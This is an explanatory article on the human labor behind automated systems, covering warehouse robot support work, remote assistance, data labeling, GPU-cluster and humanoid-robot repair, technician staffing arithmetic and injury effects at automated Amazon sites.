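# Human maintenance, repair and support labor in automated systems

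## The kinds of human work behind automated systems

An automated system is a machine or software that performs a task without a person carrying out each step. Nearly every such system in use still depends on people. Technicians maintain and repair it, operators step in when its software cannot handle a situation, and other workers, often far away, label and check the data used to train its AI components. Sociologists have studied related work since the 1980s as "invisible labor", a broader term that also covers housework and care. The amount of human work automated systems need, and whether it shrinks as machines improve, affects how fast automation can spread and how well automated services keep running when something goes wrong.

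### One parcel

A Supply Chain Dive reporter toured Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington, which can handle more than a million items a day, and described how an item such as a phone charger moves through it. A worker unloads the charger from a truck onto a conveyor belt. At a fixed station, another worker takes it from a plastic bin and stows it by hand in a "pod", a tall shelving unit. Low wheeled robots carry the pods around a fenced floor, and when a customer orders the charger, one brings the right pod to a picker. A projector lights up the correct shelf, and the picker takes the charger out. Machines measure some items and cut the wrapping to fit, while people pack orders of several items together. Workers then take the packages to the dock and load them into trailers.

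Amazon's list of fulfillment center jobs includes a "water spider", a role taken from Toyota's production methods, who keeps stations stocked with goods and packing supplies. It also includes an "amnesty" responder, who walks onto the robot floor to retrieve items that have fallen off the pods. The responder wears a vest that signals nearby robots to slow down and steer around them. At Amazon's Kent fulfillment center, these responders also restart stalled robots. Amazon lists maintenance technicians and flow control specialists as jobs that the robots created.

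Some of the people who support an automated system may work on another continent. *The eyes of Amazon* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2022) found that cameras above some stowing stations used software that Amazon called 95% accurate to register where each product went. The remaining cases went to reviewers in India and Costa Rica, who watched the clip and decided whether the product was on the shelf and, if so, where.

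The unloader, stower, picker and loader do jobs that Amazon has yet to automate at Kent, while the floor monitor, technician and video reviewer have jobs because of automation. Both groups are part of the system's human dependency, meaning the human work without which an automated system stops or degrades. Better machines affect the two groups differently. A good enough robot arm would eliminate the picker's job but add another machine to the technician's round.

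### Maintenance, exceptions and data

The support work falls into three kinds, which differ in what sets them off and when they happen.

**Data work** is the human labeling, rating, writing and checking of data that developers use to build or run AI systems. Much of it takes place before deployment. For instance, people outline packages in thousands of photographs to train a vision model to tell adjacent boxes apart. Data work continues during operation whenever the developer wants to check or update the model.

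**Exception handling** happens during operation, usually at short notice. An exception is a situation that a machine cannot resolve alone even though nothing in it is broken. *Teleoperations*, by the American warehouse-robot maker Symbotic, lists typical causes: a spill on the floor, a box with an open flap, or a case sitting at the wrong angle. Symbotic's robots usually recover by themselves. When one does not, an operator can shut down a small section of the system and climb in, or steer the robot from outside using its cameras. This direct remote control is called teleoperation.

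A lighter form is remote assistance, in which a distant person answers a machine's request for advice and the machine keeps control of its movements. Plus One Robotics, which sells vision systems for robot arms that pick up packages, uses remote workers called "crew chiefs". A crew chief receives a picture of the pile and draws a boundary around the package the arm should take next. According to Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*, a request takes about ten seconds on average. Before the company had this service, someone had to walk over to the arm, which took minutes, mostly spent walking.

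**Maintenance and repair labor** is hands-on work that prevents breakdowns or restores broken equipment. Workers do it on a schedule, when a part wears out, or after a failure. It can take far longer than handling an exception. In *Behind the Curtain*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech program, a researcher who spent a year in a robotics lab describes repairs to a humanoid robot that often took several people from several days to two weeks. Even experienced repairers made mistakes partway through and had to take everything apart again. A laboratory prototype is an extreme case because nobody has yet designed it for quick servicing, so these repair times don't represent those for mass-produced conveyors or warehouse robots.

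The boundaries between these kinds of work are unclear in practice. During a press visit to Amazon's robotic warehouses, a worker used a joystick to move a floor robot that had stopped working properly (Fortune, 2024). This was exception handling if the robot had only lost its place, but the start of a repair if a motor had failed, and a worker in that position may not know which. When a four-legged robot in the Just Tech researcher's lab lost contact with its control system, two engineers laughed and said there were thirty possible causes.

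Exception handling and data work overlap more systematically. When a Plus One crew chief draws a boundary to free the robot arm, the company also uses the drawing to train its next model, with no further labeling. Amazon's video reviewers settled individual stowing cases, and the software learned from their answers. The trigger still determines how to classify such work. If a machine or a transaction is waiting for the answer, the person is handling an exception, whatever the company later does with the record.

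### The removal test

A useful way to judge how much a machine depends on a group of workers is to imagine removing only that group and ask what would stop and how soon. The number of people around the machine is a poor guide. The exercise gives separate results for the amount of work the group did, for example in hours per thousand parcels, and for how long its absence would take to show.

An automated system's daily operation can depend more on workers who contribute fewer hours. A few floor monitors supply a tiny share of a warehouse's labor hours, but without them fallen items would begin to block the robots within a shift. The labelers who prepared a vision model may have worked far more hours, but if they all left tomorrow, the model would sort packages as well as it does today.

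The first few hours of the test understate how much a system depends on a group of workers, because other staff can cover for missing colleagues for a while. Work finished before deployment cannot be withdrawn, so for data work the test measures what would happen to corrections and later versions. A fully automated system, in the strict sense, would keep running indefinitely with every group gone, including the people who maintain it.

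The delays for the four familiar systems below differ widely. They are rough estimates based on how each system works, because operators rarely run this experiment on purpose.

| System | Workers withdrawn | What happens | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Mechanics and inspectors | It keeps running until a door, brake or control fault stops it, or its safety certificate lapses | Weeks to months |
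| Elevator | People who free trapped passengers | Nothing, until a car stops between floors | At the next stoppage |
| Robotaxi fleet | Remote assistants | Cars stay stuck wherever the software finds no safe way on | Minutes to hours |
| Robotaxi fleet | Depot workers who charge, clean and repair | Cars drop out of service one after another | Hours to days |
| Chatbot | Data workers | The current model answers as before; corrections and later models suffer | Months |
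| Chatbot | Data-center technicians and on-call engineers | Failed servers pile up and outages last longer | Hours to weeks |
| Self-checkout | Store attendant | The lane locks at the first age check or weight mismatch | Minutes |
| Self-checkout | Customer | Nobody scans anything | At once |

The elevator comes closest to complete automation. Until the middle of the twentieth century, many elevators had human operators. That job has almost disappeared, but elevators still need mechanics. Passengers seldom think about them because so much time passes between a mechanic's work and a passenger's ride.

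A robotaxi fleet also looks driverless to its passengers, but the human work behind it takes effect much sooner. According to the Just Tech essay, the chief safety officer of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the US Senate in early 2026 that remote workers in the Philippines step in when a car meets a situation it cannot resolve alone. The effect of losing these workers would depend on how often the cars need help and whether a car can at least pull over when no one responds.

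A chatbot's trained model is a fixed file of numbers, so it does not degrade when the people who rated its answers stop working, though it does go out of date. How much worse its successor would be without human raters depends on how far developers can replace their ratings with ratings from other models.

Self-checkout automates little of a cashier's work. The machine looks up prices and takes payment, but the customer does the scanning and bagging. The social critic Ivan Illich named such unpaid tasks "shadow work" in 1980, and pumping one's own gasoline is another common example. If a cashier needs two minutes to scan a basket and the customer needs four, self-checkout cuts the store's paid time to a few seconds of an attendant's attention but doubles the human time spent scanning. The customer, who would otherwise have stood and waited, may not mind. But a store that counts only paid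 hours will record a large saving from automation, even though most of the work has shifted to customers.

### Three senses of "hidden"

Writers often call the labor behind automation hidden. The word can mean three different things, and a worker can be hidden in one sense but visible in the other two.

Customers may not see the work. Fortune (2019) reported that some owners of Amazon's Cloud Cam, a home security camera with automatic motion detection, did not learn from its terms and conditions that people were training the software. Reviewers watched clips that Amazon said customers had submitted voluntarily. The Bureau's reporters found that reviewers in India also worked on footage from Amazon Go shops, where cameras detect what customers take and Amazon bills their cards. Amazon's marketing never claimed that the shops were entirely unstaffed. The usual name for human work that customers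 believe a machine has done is ghost work, from a 2019 book by Mary L. Gray and Siddharth Suri.

Colleagues can be equally unaware. The Bureau interviewed nine Amazon stowers, and one knew that footage from the stowing stations could be sent abroad for review. The sample is small. Amazon disputed some of the article's allegations and described its evidence as a handful of anecdotes.

Work may also be missing from the operator's payroll because a vendor or contractor employs the person who does it. In April 2026 Symbotic advertised for a specialist to join its customer support group and resolve problems by temporarily taking control of robots (*Robot Teleoperations Support Specialist*, 2026). A retailer that buys such support will record a service charge but no additional employee. Building owners have long bought elevator maintenance in the same way. Work that is on the operator's payroll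 can still be hidden from customers. The Bureau described Amazon's video reviewers as Amazon employees, but most shoppers had no idea that they existed.

Finally, the work may be missing from statistics or be recorded where people are unlikely to look for it. Industry figures generally assign workers to their employer's industry, so a robot technician employed by a vendor does not count as a warehouse worker, even after years in the same warehouse. A reviewer in Hyderabad appears in India's figures, if anywhere, and payroll surveys miss self-employed people who label data through online platforms. Employment statistics also leave out customers who use self-checkout. Riders rarely meet elevator mechanics and building owners rarely employ them, but they are easy to find in US statistics because the government gives them their own occupational category.

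This last condition distorts measurement the most. When a warehouse replaces some of its own staff with a robot contract, the rise in its measured output per hour of labor overstates the true saving because the calculation leaves out the vendor's hours.

### Relocation or removal

People who study automation disagree about how it affects the total amount of human work, and some hold that it mostly relocates the work. The Just Tech researcher argues that the labor behind "autonomous" behavior does not disappear and only becomes harder to trace. Amazon makes a similar claim more cheerfully. In WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*, a report on the company's Delaware warehouse, Amazon officials say automation shifts jobs from physical labor to quality management and robot maintenance. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider visit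 to Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, describes more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting there. The researcher wants credit and protection for the relocated workers, while Amazon wants to reassure its staff. Neither gives a count of hours worked before and after automation.

The opposing view is that automation removes most of the work. Its best evidence so far comes from Amazon's internal planning. According to Gizmodo, the New York Times obtained documents in which the company expected robots to help it avoid hiring 600,000 workers. In the documents, Amazon's site in Shreveport, Louisiana, has about 25% fewer workers than it would have needed without automation, and the company intends to copy the design in about 40 facilities. Amazon's head of worldwide operations responded that the company has a record of putting such savings into new roles. Business Insider also reported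 an Amazon plan for "fully automated" delivery stations, according to GeekWire, though an Amazon spokesperson called the details inaccurate. "Fully automated" presumably refers to parcel handling and excludes upkeep.

Automation may also threaten support jobs. Plus One Robotics tested whether an AI model could replace its crew chiefs, using 6,000 of their past decisions. Experienced crew chiefs judged about 80% of the model's choices acceptable, while crew chiefs' choices succeed on the first attempt more than 95% of the time. The company kept its crew chiefs in charge and is considering the model as an aid to them. Symbotic analyzes remote rescues for patterns so that its robots will need fewer of them.

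Working in a warehouse may not make it easier to predict how automation will affect jobs there. In IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at Amazon, could not predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. If a warehouse cuts a hundred pickers and hires ten technicians, some work has moved and much more has disappeared, so both sides can cite it. The relevant measure is the remaining human share, which is the human hours needed per unit of output after automation divided by the hours needed before. It depends heavily on whose hours are counted. Leaving out vendors' technicians, overseas reviewers and customers at self-checkout makes automation look more complete than it is. Counting new technical jobs but ignoring the hiring that automation prevented makes it look less complete.

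## Why machines need technicians

The amount of human work that remains after automation depends partly on how often machines break and how long people spend fixing them. Engineers can measure both, and they now publish fairly detailed figures for AI data centers, but little public data exists for humanoid robots.

### Before or after the breakdown

Corrective maintenance means repairing a machine after it has failed. Preventive maintenance, such as an elevator mechanic's regular visits, follows a schedule based on dates or hours of use, whether or not anything seems wrong. In predictive maintenance, the timing depends on sensor readings. For example, if a motor runs hotter each week, a technician replaces it before it seizes.

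Whether to replace a part on a schedule depends on how it tends to fail. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of failures in AI computing clusters, describes the classic pattern as a "bath-tub" curve. Systematic failures cluster at the start and end of a machine's life, and failures in the flat stretch between are mostly random. Scheduled replacement is useful near the end, when parts are wearing out. In the middle years, a new part is about as likely to fail as the old one, and it may have a manufacturing defect that would already have shown up in the old one.

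Failures can be predicted only if they give some warning. Lablup, which manages AI computing clusters, searched 751 monitoring metrics for signs that came before ten failures of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Lablup (2026) reports in *From Detection to Recovery* that no single metric stood out across the different types of failure. Ten failures are too few to rule out prediction, and the company is now building models that combine many signals.

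In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 65% of data-center operators said they would let a suitably trained AI system make decisions about predictive maintenance, but only 16% would let one change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment.

Even if failures could be predicted perfectly, someone would still have to replace the part. With that warning, a technician could come at a quiet hour with the right component, before the fault stopped anything else.

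### One repair, step by step

Software now does some other parts of the job in Google's data centers. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that has run there for six months, across more than 50 clusters.

Repair begins with detection. Monitoring software continuously checks error logs and sensor data, and takes a machine offline if something looks wrong. People do little at this stage, but the software catches only the faults that someone set it up to catch. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU memory error on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, once persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset.

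Next, Google's test software diagnoses the machine by putting it through many hours of stress tests. If it fails them, the HardwareDx model looks for the faulty part among more than 100 replaceable components. The model treats the machine as a network of connected parts and estimates the probability that each one is faulty. The connections help because similar errors on several neighboring GPUs suggest a fault in something they share. Once the model identifies a likely part, the software looks up the repair plan for that type of component. For a suspect processor, the plan is to reseat it (take it out and plug it back in), then swap it, and finally swap the motherboard.

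Reaching and replacing a part is physical work. A technician goes to the rack, opens the machine and carries out the instruction. One version of HardwareDx recommends only actions that technicians have taken before in similar cases. An unusual instruction could lead someone to swap a high-voltage component with the power on, or make technicians lose trust in the system.

The machine then goes through the same tests and returns to service if it passes. If it fails, the software makes another diagnosis, taking into account what the technician has already tried. After a set number of rounds, the case goes to expert technicians, who diagnose it themselves.

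Google compared HardwareDx with its previous software by randomly assigning machines to one or the other. Average downtime was 18.3% shorter for machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, based on 225 repairs, and 16.1% shorter for machines with Google's own TPU chips, based on 2,567 repairs. The H100 figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. Automated diagnosis covered 93.9% of cases on the H100 machines, up from 83.1%.

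The older software used many hundreds of rules that engineers wrote and updated by hand, and it already diagnosed most faults. So the new model saves work mainly for those engineers and for the experts who handle the hard cases. Technicians benefit when a better diagnosis saves them an unnecessary part replacement, but they still have to carry out every repair attempt. The model also requires data work, because experts had to review past repairs and label the faulty component.

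### How many technicians a fleet needs

Availability is the share of time in which a machine is able to work. Engineers calculate it from two averages:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each robot runs 20 hours a day and fails once per 1,000 hours of operation on average. A technician takes two hours to fix each failure, so availability is 1,000 ÷ 1,002, or 99.8%. Even at that availability, the fleet runs 20,000 hours a day and produces 20 failures and 40 hours of repair work, enough to fill the eight-hour shifts of five technicians with no idle time.

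In general, repair hours per day equal the number of robots, times their daily running hours, times the hours per repair, divided by the mean time between failures. The technicians' workload is therefore proportional to the size of the fleet and inversely proportional to its reliability.

| Robots | Hours between failures | Hours per repair | Failures per day | Technicians, no idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
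| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

In the last row, the fleet is ten times larger, but each robot is ten times more reliable, so the same five people can look after it.

A real operator would need more than five technicians. If failures occur at random, a day with 29 instead of 20 is not unusual. If the fleet runs every day and technicians work five days a week, keeping five on duty takes seven on the payroll. Technicians also need time to walk to the robots, order parts and do scheduled servicing.

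The time to repair in the availability formula runs from the breakdown to the return to service, so it includes the wait for tests, parts or a free technician as well as the time a person spends working. On Delta, one GPU fault took a machine out for 23 hours, hardly any of it labor, because operators had to let the machine finish its other jobs before rebooting it. Google's 18% cut in downtime likewise doesn't mean that technicians worked 18% fewer hours.

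### Failures in AI computing

Thousands of GPUs work in lockstep to train a large AI model, so one broken part can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training that model on up to 16,384 GPUs, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

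Software kept the training run going by restarting it from a saved copy, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. That count doesn't cover the separate job of repairing broken servers, which a restart doesn't fix.

The frequency of interruptions can be calculated as in the robot example. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one fails about every 26 minutes on average.

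*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. If the Llama 3 servers held eight GPUs each, their rate was about 3.8, so the newer machines seem to fail less often. Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause, but Meta reduced it to fourth by fixing specific defects and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Memory faults are now the most common cause.

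Larger clusters still fail often despite such gains. Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes in a job on 100,000 GPUs. If each failure stalled the whole job for ten minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Meta divides the GPUs into groups so that the healthy groups can keep working while a broken one recovers, which raises useful time to 80%.

Software in these clusters removes faulty servers and reboots frozen ones without help. It does much worse with servers that keep running but produce wrong numbers. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

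Some failures don't need a technician. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting AI training quickly, separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73%, so no single figure applies to every cluster.

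A 100,000-GPU cluster with a failure every 18 minutes has 80 failures a day. If 78% came from hardware and each of those took two hours of hands-on work, roughly 16 technicians could keep up, working eight-hour shifts without idle time. The two hours come from the robot example, and some of the hardware faults would need only a reboot. The estimate also excludes the people who look after the building.

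### Finding people to do it

Data center buildings need a lot of maintenance. In the Uptime Institute survey, 56% of operators who had suffered a damaging outage in the past three years named power as the main cause of the latest one. Far fewer named cooling or network faults.

In 2026, 53% of operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 38% lacked electrical skills, up from 25% in 2023. Hale (2026) reports in *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* that half of US data-center technician jobs are advertised for more than a month. Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Oracle are working with colleges to train more people, according to Valley (2026) in *Tech companies enlist colleges to help them train data center workers*.

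These figures show that technicians are scarce, but data centers may still need few of them. Valley notes that the centers create mostly construction jobs, with some long-term technician posts. Even a small workforce can be hard to recruit in an industry expanding this fast. When posts are unfilled, a broken server or power unit stays out of service until someone qualified is free to repair it.

Operators also rely on vendors for some repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience with its AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month and many faults needed vendor repair.

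### Humanoid robots at work

A humanoid robot is likely to break more often than a server, because it carries loads, bends its joints thousands of times a day and sometimes bumps into things, while a server sits still in a cooled room. The best-known deployment so far is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure had its second-generation robot load sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

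Figure reports that its robot had "minimal hardware failures" but gives no count. The forearm failed most often. It packs three directions of movement into a tight, hot space, and a circuit board there passed signals to the wrist motors. In its next model, Figure removed that board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor controller directly to the main computer. A redesign like this can permanently remove the repair work those parts required.

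Figure also tracked interventions, which it defines as times when a person has to pause or reset the robot, and aimed for zero per shift. Assembly Magazine, a manufacturing trade publication, pointed out that the company had not shared data on how well the robots met its targets. A robot could meet the intervention goal and still need repairs, because a technician can replace a worn forearm between shifts without causing an intervention.

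The robot also ran for too short a time to establish high reliability. Even if it had run all 1,250 hours without a failure, one could say with 95% confidence only that it averaged more than about 420 hours between failures. At 420 hours, the fleet of 1,000 robots in the earlier example would need 12 technicians instead of five. Since the forearm was the "top" failure point, there must have been several failures, and the true average may well be lower.

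In *Robots don't run themselves* (2026), Christopher Bower, an executive at the staffing company HireArt, argues that the workforce needed to operate and maintain robots limits their adoption more than the technology does. The article describes companies building a permanent core of trained operators and technicians and using temporary workers at new sites. HireArt supplies contract workers, so it has an interest in Bower's argument, and the article gives no failure rates or staffing numbers to support it.

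### Swapping in a spare

Operators can avoid waiting for repairs by keeping spare machines. When a robot fails, a spare takes over within minutes and the broken one goes to a workshop. AI clusters already work this way. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU training run that kept four spare servers for the 60 in use and had hardware problems almost every week.

Spares greatly improve service availability, but they don't reduce the number of failures. The 1,000-robot fleet still needs 40 hours of repair work a day, plus the time to move robots to and from the workshop. With spares, the operator can choose when and where repairs happen, so technicians can work normal hours at a proper bench, where they may be faster.

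The number of spares an operator needs depends on how long repairs take. With 20 failures a day and a three-day turnaround, about 60 robots are in the workshop at any time, so the operator needs 60 spares just to cover for them. If all the technicians left, the working fleet would start to shrink at once, and 60 more spares would delay that by only three days. Spares can also be expensive. Cui and colleagues estimated that a large system with Delta's availability, 99.5% per machine, would need 5% to 20% extra capacity, at a cost of more than $1 million a month in their example. Raising availability to 99.9% would cut the extra capacity to a quarter of that amount.

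Repaired machines may also be less reliable than new ones. According to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines in one GPU cluster that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the operators excluded them from large training runs. In Lablup's 63-server cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. A pool of spares can gradually fill with such machines.

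Spares eliminate repair only when machines rarely fail within their working lives, so that the operator can leave the broken ones in place and replace the whole set when it is out of date. Microsoft's Project Natick came close with a sealed data center on the seabed that nobody could enter. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that under 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Possible explanations are the nitrogen atmosphere inside and the absence of people, who bump into equipment and pull out cables. Failures still accumulate, and a sealed center will probably fall behind a maintained one over longer periods, according to the paper.

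Operators in the Uptime survey replace servers after about 41 months. At Natick's failure rate, about 2% extra servers would cover that period without repairs. If the lower of IBM's monthly rates applied to whole servers, more than half would have failed by then, and abandoning them would be far too costly. In the 1,000-robot example, each robot fails every 50 days, so an operator who replaced failed robots instead of repairing them would have to buy about 7,300 a year.

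## Human work in automated warehouses

The technicians who keep warehouse robots running are usually a minority of the people in the building. Most of the others handle goods that the machines cannot, or clear small blockages that require no repairs. No warehouse yet runs entirely without people, according to Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school. Amazon, Walmart and Kroger have all spent heavily on automated warehouses, with very different results.

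### Who responds when something goes wrong

The jobs around warehouse robots differ most when the normal flow of goods stops. The table shows a typical division of work. Job titles vary, and at a small site one person may do several of these jobs.

| Worker | Typical problem | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Picker at a robot-fed station | The bin is empty or the item in it is damaged | Reports it on the screen and takes the same product from another pod; someone else recounts the bin later |
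| Stower | The barcode won't scan or the item doesn't fit | Sets the item aside for a colleague who relabels or repacks it |
| Floor responder | A fallen item or a stalled robot blocks a route | Walks onto the robot floor, picks up the item or restarts the robot |
| Cell operator | A case jams inside a fenced group of machines | Stops that group, clears the jam and restarts it |
| Technician | The same fault returns after a restart | Finds and replaces the worn part |
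| Control-room staff | One area falls behind and parcels pile up in front of it | Slow the release of new orders, move people, or route work around the blockage |

A single mishap can involve several kinds of workers. If a bottle falls off a pod and bursts, a responder cleans the floor. A robot that drives through the spill may lose its grip and stop, and if its wheels need replacing, a technician takes it away. Meanwhile, control room staff close that part of the floor, and other robots take longer routes.

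How urgent a fault is depends on whether anything else can do the machine's job. A technician can leave one stalled floor robot among thousands for later, but will drop other work to fix a sorting machine that every parcel passes through.

Walmart uses Symbotic machines in the regional distribution centers that supply its stores. Robotics 24/7's *Symbotic and Walmart Expand Partnership to Implement Automation* reports that when the companies expanded their partnership in 2022, they named cell operator and maintenance technician as new jobs the system would create. The machines need workers in both of these skilled jobs, and the number of workers depends on how often the machines fail.

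### Planned hand-offs and failed attempts

Warehouse software stores the size and weight of most products, so it can send an item such as a large bag of dog food straight to a manual station before a robot tries to pick it up. This costs little beyond the ordinary labor of picking. A failed robot attempt costs more because someone has to find the dropped or stuck item, often by walking to it, before the machine can continue.

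Amazon's Vulcan robot uses force sensors to handle items with a sense of touch, according to GeekWire. When the company introduced Vulcan in 2025, it said the robot could pick and stow about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores, and that people would handle the items it could not move. That figure does not measure how often the robot fails on the types of item it can handle, and 75% of item types may be more or less than 75% of the items customers order.

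A hypothetical warehouse shows why both numbers matter. It has 500,000 items to pick each day, and a person picks 200 an hour, so picking everything by hand takes 2,500 hours. Each failed robot attempt takes two minutes of a person's time.

| Share of items given to robots | Robot success rate | Hours of manual picking | Hours spent on failures | Remaining human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 625 | 625 | 50% |
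| 75% | 99% | 625 | 125 | 30% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 625 | 13 | 26% |
| 95% | 95% | 125 | 792 | 37% |
| 95% | 99% | 125 | 158 | 11% |

At a 95% success rate, robots that handle three quarters of the items save only half the human time. Raising the success rate to 99% saves more labor than extending the robots to 95% of the items. Below 85% success, they save no labor, because a person needs 18 seconds to pick an item and two minutes to deal with a failure. The table excludes technicians' time, which would raise every figure in the last column.

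These results are sensitive to the two minutes allowed for each physical failure. Amazon's stowing cameras left about 5% of cases to reviewers abroad. At 500,000 stows a day, that would be 25,000 video clips, which would take about 140 hours to review at 20 seconds each. People on the floor would need far longer to handle the same number of physical failures. A company can therefore tolerate a fairly high hand-off rate when people can handle the cases remotely.

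### Amazon's million robots

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, in a network of more than 300 facilities. FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* compared that number with the company's 1.56 million employees. The comparison is a poor measure of automation because many of the robots only carry shelves. The robot count is more useful for estimating maintenance work. The average is about 3,300 robots per facility, which would keep about 17 technicians busy at each site at the failure rate of the earlier hypothetical fleet.

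Amazon's average staffing per facility fell to about 670 employees in 2024, the lowest in at least 16 years, according to GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal. The drop may partly reflect the opening of many small sites. GeekWire also credits automation for a rise in packages shipped per employee, from 175 a year to nearly 3,870 a year over a decade. These figures cannot measure warehouse productivity, because 175 a year is less than one package per working day. Most of the increase probably came from Amazon starting to deliver many of its own packages during that decade instead of handing them to other carriers.

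Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon Robotics, said Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, requires 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles, according to FreightWaves. But the site has about 25% fewer workers overall than it would without automation, according to the company's internal documents.

The two figures are compatible because technicians are a small group. In a 2021 press release, Amazon promised more than 1,000 jobs at the planned warehouse, so the example in the table uses a conventional site that would need 1,000 workers. The table assumes that automation cuts the total to 750 while the number of technicians rises by 30%.

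| Technicians before | Technicians after | Other workers before | Other workers after | Technician jobs gained per 100 other jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 950 | 685 | 6 |
| 100 | 130 | 900 | 620 | 11 |
| 200 | 260 | 800 | 490 | 19 |

Even if one worker in five had initially been a technician, the new technical jobs would replace fewer than a fifth of the other jobs lost. The documents also projected a deeper cut at Shreveport, which Longport's *Amazon Memos Point To Robot Takeover* puts at 25% to 50% fewer workers. With a 50% cut and 100 technicians at the start, there would be about 6 new technician jobs for every 100 other jobs lost.

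The example assumes that both percentages have the same baseline, which is doubtful. Dresser's 30% is presumably relative to Amazon's older warehouses. If Shreveport also ships more parcels than those warehouses, its number of technicians per parcel is less than 30% higher than theirs, and may not be higher at all.

Amazon has trained more than 700,000 employees since 2019. GeekWire describes this as training for maintenance and technical jobs, but Dresser's statement covered various programs, many of them about working with advanced technology. World Trade Scanner's *Amazon Plans to Replace 160,000 Jobs with in Workforce of 1.2mn Robots* reports that Amazon's apprenticeship in mechatronics, the combination of mechanics and electronics that robot technicians need, trained nearly 5,000 people over the same period, less than 1% of the 700,000. The same article puts robot technicians' pay at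 around $24.45 an hour. Issue Number One gives a sector-wide figure of about $21 for order fillers and people who move materials, so technicians earn modestly more.

### Hiring that never happens

Weise (2025) described internal Amazon documents in the New York Times article *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots*. As Nusca (2025) summarized it in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. That is about 13% of the almost 1.2 million people Amazon employs there. The larger figure of 600,000 covers the period up to 2033.

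Amazon responded that the documents reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy. But its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had already said in June 2025 that the company would need fewer people for many warehouse jobs (Ticong, 2025, *Amazon's Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%*), so the dispute is mainly about how large the reduction will be.

Ticong reports that robots assist with about 75% of Amazon's deliveries, while the internal documents set a goal of automating 75% of operations. A parcel counts as robot-assisted if a machine carried its shelf to a picker, even if people unloaded, stowed, picked and packed it. Amazon can therefore have robots assisting with 75% of deliveries and still be far from its goal.

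An interviewee in Fortune (2025) was more optimistic, insisting that adding robots to a hypothetical 1,000-person warehouse would not reduce the number of employees. The interviewee argued that more robots would allow more orders, which would bring more exceptions for people to handle and more machines for them to fix.

This is possible, and it doesn't contradict the internal plans. If a site doubles its output with the same 1,000 people, nobody loses a job, but each parcel takes half as many human hours, and Amazon doesn't open a second warehouse that it would otherwise have built and staffed. Headcount at the first site stays level only as long as orders grow as fast as output per worker, and Amazon cannot count on doubling its orders each time its robots improve.

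### Injuries and turnover

The people who remain do different work, and the change affects their health. A 2025 study by Brad Greenwood of George Mason University and colleagues compared injuries at Amazon's automated fulfillment centers with injuries elsewhere in the company's network. Issue Number One reports that severe injuries were 40% lower at the automated sites, while non-severe injuries such as sprains and strains were 77% higher.

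Robots that bring shelves to people remove much of the walking, lifting and forklift traffic that can cause serious accidents. They also remove pauses, because pickers who used to walk between shelves now stand at a station and repeat the same few movements, at a pace that depends partly on how quickly the next shelf arrives. Greenwood attributes the injuries and the resulting turnover to the higher throughput.

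The total number of injuries can rise even when severe injuries fall. At a site with 100 injuries a year, half of them severe, automation would reduce the severe injuries to 30 and raise the milder ones, such as sprains, to about 89, for a total of 119. The total would fall only if more than about 66% of injuries were severe at the start. Whether workers are better off depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a sprain, and on whether the sprains become chronic.

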